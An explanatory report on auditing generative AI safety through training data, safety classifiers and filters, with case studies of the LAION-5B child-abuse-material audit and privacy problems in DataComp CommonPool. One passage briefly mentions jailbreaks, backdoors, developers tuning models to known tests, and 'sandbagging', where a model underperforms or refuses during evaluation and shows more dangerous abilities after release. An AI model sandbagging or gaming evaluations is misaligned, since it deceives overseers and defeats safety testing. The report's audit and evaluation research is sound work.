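# Evaluating the Safety of Generative AI Beyond Outputs: Training Data, Safety Classifiers and Content Filters

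## What can be examined besides a model's outputs

Developers and outside researchers mostly judge the safety of a generative AI system by output testing, which means sending it chosen prompts, many of them intended to provoke harmful content, and scoring the text, images, audio or video it produces. But the developer of a product like ChatGPT also gathered training data, removed part of it before training, and added other models that check users' requests and the main model's responses. The datasets, the checking models and the rules for blocking are technical artefacts, which an auditor can examine separately if the developer allows it. Some serious faults, such as illegal images in a training set, are easier to find in these artefacts than in any number of responses.

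### The parts of one system

ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes most of the chain, starting with the training data. (A system card is a developer's account of a system's risks, safeguards and test results.) OpenAI trained the two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, on material from the public internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. It filtered this material to reduce personal information. To reduce explicit content, such as sexual material involving minors, it also used safety classifiers, which are models that score how likely text or images are to belong to a harmful category. Removing selected material before training is called training-data filtering. If the filters miss something, the model learns from it, and deleting the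 file later does not undo the learning.

Once the model is in use, each request meets a series of checks:

1. Upstream refusal. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and turns away violations before the image generator receives anything.
2. Input blocking. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and any uploaded images that reach the generator, and stops the job if it finds a violation.
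3. Output blocking. If the generator does produce a picture, the safety reasoning model checks that as well before the user sees it.

All three are content filters, mechanisms that block or remove content. A classifier typically scores the content, and the filter is the rule that acts on the score, usually by blocking anything above a set threshold. An accurate classifier with a badly chosen threshold makes a poor filter, so an auditor would want to see both the classifier and the threshold.

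In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, an essay for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh extends the chain at both ends, to include the decision to build a tool at all and the business model around it. The chain also includes labelling, in which people mark the examples that companies use to teach models to recognise harmful content. Marsh recounts press reports that OpenAI and Meta outsourced such work to a firm whose workers in Kenya earned between $1.30 and $2 an hour. The labels determine what a classifier will treat as harmful, so they are worth auditing too.

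### How filters find material, and how to score them

The simplest filters look for files already identified as illegal. In hash matching, software computes a short digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal files. Nobody has to open the file, and whoever holds the list doesn't need to have the pictures. This matters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. Some hashes match only exact copies, while perceptual hashes also match copies that someone has resized or compressed. Neither kind can recognise a picture that isn't on the list, so a filter needs a classifier to detect new material.

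A classifier can miss harmful items and flag harmless ones. Suppose a developer runs one over 10,000 images, of which 100 are harmful, and it flags 90 of the harmful images and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong because harmless images far outnumber harmful ones, and precision drops further as the harm becomes rarer. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its CSAM image classifier has a separate section on precision in live use.

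Lowering the threshold raises recall but normally raises the false positive rate too. Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain outside a laboratory, because computing it requires knowing how many harmful items the classifier missed. The labels in a test set provide that number, but an auditor examining a collection of billions of web images can only estimate it by searching for harmful items in some other way.

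### What output testing can establish

Output testing can prove that a fault exists with a single violating picture, and nobody needs to know how the system works inside to accept that proof. It can also compare versions. OpenAI gave the same hard prompts to Images 2.5 and its predecessor, and the share of prompts that led to a violating picture getting past every check fell from 1.64% to 1.09% for Sunburst, though a difference that small could be chance.

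*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee that a fault is absent from a system the auditor cannot see inside. OpenAI's own results show that a perfect score can be weak evidence. Neither version of Images 2.5 let a violating picture through in the extremism category, but the category probably held only 39 prompts, because every percentage in that part of the results is a multiple of 1/39. Even if those prompts were a random sample of all such requests, zero failures in 39 would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

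If a test of 3,000 prompts produced no failures, that ceiling would fall to about 0.1%, which is still a lot at the scale of these products. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's announcement of the successor model. At that rate, a fault that appears once in a million images would occur about 4,000 times a week, and a test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

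Random sampling is also a generous assumption, because the people who write a test choose what goes into it. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes output testing unreliable for failures outside the usual test sets, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns of "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms or refuses during an evaluation and shows more dangerous abilities after release. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that outputs changed depending on whether testers used the developer interface (API) or the public product, and whether web search was available. A safeguard that works in one of these settings may therefore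 fail in another.

Outputs alone also may not show where a safe result comes from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually full figures for two modes of the earlier generator, an instant mode and a thinking mode that reasons and uses tools before generating an image. OpenAI designed prompts to elicit violating images and sent them to both modes. An automated grader then judged the resulting images, and OpenAI counted how many of the violating ones each check would have caught.

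| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe results overall | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two modes look equally safe when only safe and unsafe results are counted, but they are safe for different reasons. Thinking mode tends to turn a bad request into a harmless picture, whereas instant mode draws the violating picture far more often and relies on the filters to catch it. If the filters failed or somebody found a way around them, instant mode would return violating images more than three times as often as thinking mode on these prompts. An outsider could get a hint of this difference by counting how often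 each mode returns no picture, but a missing picture does not show which check stopped it or whether the picture would have broken the rules.

The newer card, for Images 2.5, is less informative on this point. OpenAI divides the results into safe pictures, blocked attempts and violating pictures that got through, without a separate figure for each check. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe picture in 10.4% of attempts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. Nearly all the protection in that category comes from blocking. We can't work out from the published numbers how much of the blocking happened before the generator had drawn anything, so we can't tell what the model would do without its filters.

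### Data and filters in the Weidinger framework

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts evaluations into three layers by how much context they include. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components, so tests of training data and filters belong there. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. An evaluation of human interaction examines whether readers believe the errors, which depends on who they are and how the product presents its answers. An evaluation of systemic impact examines damage to public knowledge, which also depends on factors such as whether there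 are institutions that check facts.

Training data and filters belong to the capability layer, along with outputs. Weidinger and colleagues mention tools that search a dataset for private information or show how well it represents different groups, and they list filters for unsafe images and toxic language among the components that evaluators can analyse. They add that such filters can also do harm by removing a disproportionate share of content from some groups. An output test would be poorly suited to detecting this harm because it doesn't include the content that the filter removed.

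Older safety engineering developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings. Engineers examined each component for ways it could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues adopt a later approach, system safety, from the engineer Nancy Leveson. It rejects the older method for complex systems in which software and people interact freely, because the interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed. On this view, tests of data, model architecture and filters are important, but neither they nor tests of the model's outputs can ever show by themselves that a system is safe. Examining datasets and filters as well as outputs broadens evaluation within the framework's first layer but does not cover the other two.

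The Images 2.0 figures show the difficulty on a small scale, even without human users involved. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating images and the prompt check missed 156. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same images. They both missed 27, so multiplying their separate miss rates overstates how well they work together. The checks also did worse in thinking mode, where the prompt check's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. OpenAI does not explain the drop, but a plausible reason is that the violations that remain in thinking mode come from less obvious requests, which are also harder for a filter to spot. Whatever the reason, a filter's recall depends on the model it is used with, so an auditor who applies the figure to another model may be badly wrong.

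Component tests are still useful. Casper and colleagues note that engineers study parts separately so that they can find the source of a fault and fix it there. A picture that violates policy shows that something went wrong, but the developer must examine the parts to know whether to clean the data, retrain the model or adjust a threshold.

### What evaluations have covered so far

The first large surveys found that evaluators had mostly examined outputs. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations that were published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and had been applied to generative systems. It found that, among technical artefacts, they focused more on outputs than on training data, classifiers or filters. Rauh and colleagues suggest this is because companies keep the data and filters of their proprietary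 models private, while anyone can send prompts through a public API. Most of the output evaluations tested text, four tested audio and none tested video.

More recent counts are consistent with that finding but do not update it directly, because they sort evaluations by other criteria. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts, and that 166 (79%) reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Such a rate does not reflect how severe a failure is or how often people make the request. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*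 (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks, 165 of them in English only, and found that benchmarks using the same familiar label, such as "safety score", often rely on different judges and different assumptions about the attacker.

Developers report little detail about their models' social impact, which includes bias, privacy and sensitive content. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and third parties' reporting averaged 2.64. Third parties cannot supply everything that is missing, because only the developer can report authoritatively on where the training data came from. Labelling and moderation work, which shapes the classifiers, appeared in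 only about 8% of developers' reports. One interviewee at a company told the researchers that evaluations tend to run only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

The gap also exists in work on preventing AI-generated CSAM, a field with several of the most serious data and filter problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on this topic, observes that most safety assessments still test individual models with benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Methods for assessing whole systems and their safeguards are lacking, and companies may have little reason to grant the access such studies need.

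### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer gives. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, and the table lists the artefacts available with each. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and its gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result.

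| Access | What the auditor gets | What it opens to examination |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Responses of the whole system, with model and filters mixed together |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | Responses, and a partial view of the model |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | The model itself, including abilities that its safety training hides |
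| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | The dataset, the data filters, and the settings and test records of content filters |

An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell which subsystems a product contains. Casper and colleagues give the example of input and output filters, which such an auditor cannot study separately from the rest of the system. The Images 2.0 figures exist only because OpenAI could look at pictures that its filters would have kept from users.

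With white-box access, an auditor can also use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, which is far more efficient than guessing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller chosen dataset, can reveal dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. However, even unrestricted white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data, because the weights do not store the data in a form that can be examined item by item. That requires outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

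Access can differ between artefacts within a single product, so the term "black-box access" is informative only when the artefact is specified. A safety classifier is a separate model, and an auditor may have the full weights of an image generator but know nothing about the classifier used with it. Another auditor may have only black-box access to the classifier, but if they can submit images directly and read the scores, they can measure its recall and false positive rate on a labelled test set.

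*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades access separately for each artefact. For training data, the minimal level is a list of excluded topics and sources. A substantial level adds estimates of how much dual-use material (information with both peaceful and harmful applications) got past the filters. For safeguards, the substantial level includes the filter thresholds and performance figures, and the comprehensive level includes direct access to the classifiers. There is disagreement about how much of this access developers should have to grant, partly because developers fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analyses they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Auditors can download and search a public dataset without such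 an arrangement.

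## LAION-5B: searching an open image dataset for illegal material

LAION-5B was the largest public collection of captioned images when the non-profit Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION) released it in March 2022. It listed the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that some of the addresses led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Output testing could not have shown this, because a model may have learned to produce such images by combining elements of legal ones.

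### What LAION had already filtered

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images that had alt text, the short description a page displays when it cannot show the picture. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image, to discard about 90% of some 50 billion images. For each remaining image they published the address, caption, dimensions and several scores, including an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the image was to be "not safe for work" (NSFW), meaning pornographic or sexualised. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone training on the dataset had to download them from the original websites.

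LAION had designed its first filters for illegal content a year earlier, for a smaller dataset called LAION-400M. Schuhmann (2021) explains in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that CLIP compared each image with a list of category words, and the software tagged the image as NSFW, unsure or unlikely. It then deleted any image tagged NSFW or unsure if the caption contained words related to children or if CLIP associated the image with children. Schuhmann called this procedure very conservative and accepted that it would discard many harmless images.

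The NSFW tag did worse in LAION's own spot check. The team labelled 3,456 entries by hand and found 12 NSFW images, of which the tag had caught 4. It had also flagged 73 harmless images, giving it a recall of 33% and a precision of 5%. Twelve images are too few for a reliable estimate, but the weakness matters because the child-safety filters checked only images tagged as NSFW and skipped any that CLIP rated as unlikely to be NSFW.

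The LAION-5B team trained a dedicated NSFW classifier. An early version caught 96.45% of the NSFW images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. These figures are for pornography in general and don't measure how well the classifier would detect CSAM. The team also avoided commercial detection tools so that everything would remain open source. It removed content it judged illegal, again using CLIP, but only labelled the remaining NSFW images, about 3% of the dataset, and left users to decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the dataset in products, but also wrote that the labels gave confidence that training on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

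### The Stanford audit

The audit followed a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe abuse material. He had also noticed that an earlier complaint about such an entry, filed on the hosting platform Hugging Face, had gone seven months without a response. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, reported the audit's results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He explained his method to the journalist Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

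Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known CSAM. By default it accepted about five queries a second. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion images would take 37 years, and checking just the 3% that LAION had labelled NSFW would take more than a year. Thiel therefore had to select which images to check, and he began mainly with those that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be NSFW. He sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, which downloaded the images itself, so Stanford's computers did not have to.

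Someone still had to check the matches, because hash matching occasionally makes mistakes. Most US institutions are not allowed to view CSAM, even to verify it, so Thiel passed the addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff are allowed to view it. They confirmed some matches, rejected others and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age.

Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points for a wider search. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content have similar embeddings. Thiel looked up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and sent them to PhotoDNA too. He told Hendrix that the starting images had to be verified first because an unrelated one, such as a photo of a toaster, would have spoiled the search. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*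 quotes the report's figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass produced 27 matches, and the neighbour search added 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. Those yielded 88 more matches, of 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

Thiel added two checks to cover gaps in this procedure. To find images missing from the hash lists, he ran some of the unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. He also compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This comparison worked even for images no longer online.

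LAION had given everyone the outside-the-box access this audit needed, but Thiel also depended on hash lists controlled by Microsoft and NCMEC, and on a partner legally authorized to view the results. Without these, an auditor with the whole dataset could not have lawfully established what was in it.

### What the different totals count

Press reports gave at least three totals. The largest, 3,226, counts all the suspected instances that Thiel's methods found, confirmed or not. The smallest, 1,008, counts the instances that outside reviewers validated, and Bloomberg Law used it for the headline *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023). LAION later described these as links that still worked and led to "CSAM" or "likely CSAM". Emilia David's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), in The Verge, reported at least 1,679 illegal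 images. That figure matches neither count, and its basis is unclear. It may come from a different version of the report, which Thiel revised several times in the week after publication.

Thiel called his result a "significant undercount", for four reasons:

- Hash lists are incomplete, since they contain only material that somebody has already found and catalogued.
- About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, and he expected links to illegal images to disappear faster than most.
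- He did not have the copies of the images that LAION had originally processed, so he could not see what had been behind a dead link.
- The NSFW classifier that guided his choice of candidates was inaccurate, and an illegal image with a low score could easily escape the search.

For these reasons, 1,008 is a lower bound. The figure of 3,226 is a less certain lower bound, because some of the unconfirmed suspicions may have been wrong. If illegal images had disappeared at the same 30% rate as other images, the 1,008 working links would imply about 1,440 in the original dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that allowing for dead links would add perhaps 30% to 50%. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

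Even the higher figures are tiny proportions of a dataset this size. If it contained 3,226 illegal images, someone drawing entries at random would expect to look through about 1.8 million to find one. This helps explain why earlier searches had failed. After Champandard raised the alarm, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

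### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) defended its original filters in a statement and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve them. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act. Thiel's team had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could get the images taken down at the source, but LAION could not stop distributing links it didn't know about.

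Cleaning the dataset was difficult because deleting only a few thousand illegal entries would have let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and obtain a list of links to CSAM. Thiel had initially hoped to remove the illegal entries, but this problem persuaded him that the dataset needed much more drastic changes.

In August 2024, LAION announced Re-LAION-5B, a version of the dataset without the suspect links (LAION, 2024). It also removed tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links were suspect. LAION identified the links using hashes from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and reports CSAM. It compared these with hashes of the dataset's images that it had computed in early 2023 for another purpose, so nobody at LAION had to open a link.

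| Source of hashes | Matches in English part | Matches in other languages | Matches with no clear language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3P | 459 | 390 | 280 | 1,129 |
| IWF | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Thiel | 788 | 487 | 439 | 1,714 |

The totals add up to 2,861, but the lists overlapped. LAION counted 2,236 separate links and removed them all, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

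By "clean of known links", LAION means that no remaining entry exactly matches a hash on those lists as they stood in July 2024. The dataset could still contain images that no organisation had yet catalogued. It could also contain altered copies of catalogued images, because LAION used exact hashes and not perceptual ones. A broader deletion gives some protection against both. The standard version of Re-LAION-5B excludes about 65 million entries that combined an NSFW score above 0.95 with suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version lowers the score threshold to 0.45 and excludes 176 million. LAION does not estimate how much uncatalogued CSAM these deletions removed.

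LAION described 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" and said it refuted claims that there had been many thousands of links. The bound holds only for material that the partner organisations knew about and that exact matching can detect. Thiel's claim of an undercount mostly concerned material outside those limits, so the two claims are compatible. LAION also inferred that the 1,228 links beyond Stanford's 1,008 were very probably dead, but some may have been working links that Thiel never checked, since he examined only selected candidates. Thiel gave LAION 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 entries matched them, and LAION did not explain the gap in its announcement.

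Some researchers have moved to the new version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a set of 19 million rewritten captions built on Re-LAION-5B. Other teams began to check for CSAM before release. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) ran images sampled from another large web collection through PhotoDNA and removed 92 matches. For *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents, researchers used Thorn's classifier with a low threshold, to favour recall over precision, and discarded every document that contained a flagged image.

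### Hateful captions beside harmless pictures

Generators like Stable Diffusion learn from both images and their captions, but an image classifier can't judge the captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined captions in *Into the LAION's Den*, published a month before Thiel's report. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and used a language classifier called pysentimiento to score each one for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech.

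The classifier scored 0.298% of the captions in the smaller dataset above 0.5 for at least one of the three, compared with 0.344% in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues put the increase at about 12%, using the ends of their confidence intervals that give the smallest difference, and concluded that hateful content grows with scale. They acknowledge that the increase could also be explained by LAION loosening the CLIP threshold for matching captions to images between the two releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

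Birhane and colleagues' test of the NSFW filter is more relevant to safety audits. They split the English sample at 0.5, the threshold LAION recommended. About 6.25% of images above the threshold had captions that scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% of images below it, which the filter treats as safe. The filter therefore removes hateful captions disproportionately, but if it flags only 3% of images, as Schuhmann and colleagues reported, more than half of the captions scored as hateful remain. Birhane and colleagues also read samples from both sides of the threshold and found extremely toxic captions attached to inoffensive pictures.

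The percentages depend on a text classifier, pysentimiento, which makes errors. It flagged only 0.344% of captions as hateful, so if it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the total. One of the paper's examples of a high "hateful" score is a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants, which readers might classify differently. But the direct reading of captions supports the main finding. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text as well as images, and publishing the raw scores so that each developer can choose a threshold that suits its product.

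### From the dataset to the model

The links to CSAM in LAION-5B do not by themselves show that models trained on the dataset were trained on CSAM, or that the dataset is why Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that popular models "are trained directly on CSAM", which encourages the second conclusion. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) says the same of any model trained on the dataset.

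Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on only part of LAION-5B. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, they used the English part and two smaller selections, one of high-resolution images and one of images that a model had rated as attractive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) says that the earliest versions were pre-trained on the images rated as attractive. More than half of the matches from C3P and from Thiel's hashes were outside the English part. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of the model, told 404 Media that it had trained on a filtered subset. But Thiel said in his interview with Hendrix that the first models learned from a broad cross-section of the dataset that included material scored as NSFW, and that most of the CSAM he found had very high NSFW scores. Some of these images therefore probably reached the model, but the number is unknown.

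The effect of those images on what the model could do is harder to establish. Thiel's report says their presence does not necessarily mean they drastically influenced the output beyond the model's ability to combine what it had learned about sexual activity and about children, but that they probably had some influence. Duplicates increase the concern because models are more likely to reproduce images that are repeated in their training data, which here could mean images of a specific victim. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn likewise attributes the unusual danger of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to both the CSAM in its training data and the combination of explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children. Separating these causes cleanly would require training one model with the illegal images and one without, which no researcher could lawfully do.

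Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safeguards, and estimated that there were probably thousands of such models. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, a day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), and did not cite the audit. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Thorn's case study, published that November, reported that models derived from version 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating CSAM in offender communities on the dark web.

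### The argument over open datasets

Thiel could do this audit only because LAION had published its data. He told Hendrix that he expected critics to treat the findings as an argument against open models. But he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted outsiders to be able to audit their training data too. Birhane and colleagues also argue for independent scrutiny, because a company's audit of itself is less credible. The public knows about problems in the training data for Google's Imagen only because its developers chose to report them. They examined LAION-400M, which they had used for the first research version, and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They judged it unfit for public use, and Google says it never released that version.

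Publication also meant that LAION distributed links to illegal images for 21 months, and anyone who downloaded the full set of pictures probably came to possess some of them. LAION could not recall those copies or enforce its advice on research use, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that companies made substantial use of the dataset in commercial models anyway. According to IT World Canada, Thiel's report concluded that, ideally, web-scale datasets would stay in research settings and developers would use better-curated data for models they release to the public. Thiel told 404 Media that the LAION datasets should probably be "scratched", except perhaps for some copies kept for research.

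Making the dataset public did not lead to a quick audit, either. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, had already written in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal links but could not guarantee it had found them all. Thiel believes LAION could have filtered out every known illegal image during collection if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. Birhane and colleagues say outside audits are difficult because examining such a dataset takes more work than assembling it. Downloading the English part alone required 6.2 terabytes of storage.

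On balance, the evidence supports inspecting datasets more strongly than publishing them without restriction. The most important checks in the Stanford audit were comparisons with hash lists. A developer could run those on a private dataset before training, or let a child-protection body run them. Independent researchers would still need access to verify the results and to look for problems that nobody had thought to check for, such as the hateful captions. LAION has moved some way towards controlled access by requiring people who download Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to research use. Other open datasets have gone unchecked for years. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported illegal images of children in a dataset that had been available for download since June 2019, and had them removed.

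## DataComp CommonPool: personal data and the people a filter removes

DataComp CommonPool is a list of web addresses and captions for 12.8 billion images, more than twice as many as in LAION-5B. A group that included several of LAION-5B's creators built it from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and released it as a follow-up in April 2023. Rachel Hong, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, later led two audits of it. One searched the images and captions for personal information, and the other examined a filter that developers commonly use to choose which entries to train on.

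Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues built CommonPool for a competition (*DataComp*, 2023). In its main track, entrants train the same model with the same code and compete by selecting better data from the pool. The pool therefore had to be mostly unfiltered, but the curators removed some material. They extracted about 88 billion image-caption pairs from web snapshots dating from 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They discarded the roughly 19% of these pairs that classifiers flagged as NSFW, a category that included obscene and threatening text as well as explicit images. They also removed near-copies of images in their test sets, then picked 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs at random.

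To protect privacy, the curators ran the SCRFD face detector over the images and published the position of every face it found. The script that downloads CommonPool blurs those areas by default. In the curators' own test, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, and Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, found 93.8%. Users can switch the blurring off, and the published positions make it easy to cut the faces out. The curators did not run software to remove email addresses or identity numbers, and they warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data.

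### Searching a sample for personal data

The 2025 audit *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* used the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the whole. That was too many to check by hand, so the researchers used software to narrow the search. One program read any text inside the images, and another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched this text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio made many mistakes, such as treating random strings of digits as bank account numbers, so the researchers counted only items that a person had confirmed.

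They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children. They also found 142 entries that linked a person's full name with their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Faces appeared in 139 of these, and SCRFD had missed the face in 20. Blurring the faces in the other 119 would not have made those people anonymous, because the text still named them.

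Some of the personal data was in the hidden tags that cameras attach to photos. CommonPool's download script saves these tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and 28.6% of the 5,000 that the researchers examined gave precise coordinates.

The researchers counted résumés most carefully. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. They then searched for each person online and kept the 168 documents that matched a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Most included contact details, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

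To test the blurring, they ran Rekognition on 100,000 random entries and inspected the 1,445 images where it detected a face but SCRFD had not. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face.

### From the sample to 12.8 billion entries

Because the entries came from a random sample, the researchers could scale these counts up to the whole dataset.

| | Résumés of people found online | Images whose faces SCRFD missed |
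|---|---|---|
| Entries searched | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Confirmed by hand | 168 | 854 |
| Entries in CommonPool per entry searched | 1,000 | 128,000 |
| Simple estimate for all of CommonPool | 168,000 | 109 million |
| Published range | 136,000–200,000 | 100–119 million |

The estimates are given as ranges because another random sample would have contained slightly more or fewer résumés. For rare items, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, which is about 13 for a count of 168. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which here gives a range of 143,000 to 193,000 résumés. The published range is wider because the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction to account for the greater chance that at least one interval is wrong when a study reports several.

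Sampling error is probably the smaller part of the uncertainty, and both estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. The résumé estimate leaves out real people who have no public profile, and the text-reading program recognised only 68% of the words in a test on 100 images. The face estimate leaves out about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more. Of the image links in the 12.8 million entries, 21.4% no longer worked.

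The total number of missed faces is also a poor measure of how much harm the failure could do. Most of the missed faces covered fewer than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so they would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images also contained a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At the same rates, all of CommonPool would contain about 6.7 million images (plus or minus 2 million) with an unblurred face and a name, and about 6 million with a young child's unblurred face.

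beSpacific's *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data* quotes MIT Technology Review as reporting that CommonPool probably contains millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and similar documents. The current version of the audit confirms that CommonPool contains such documents but doesn't estimate how many.

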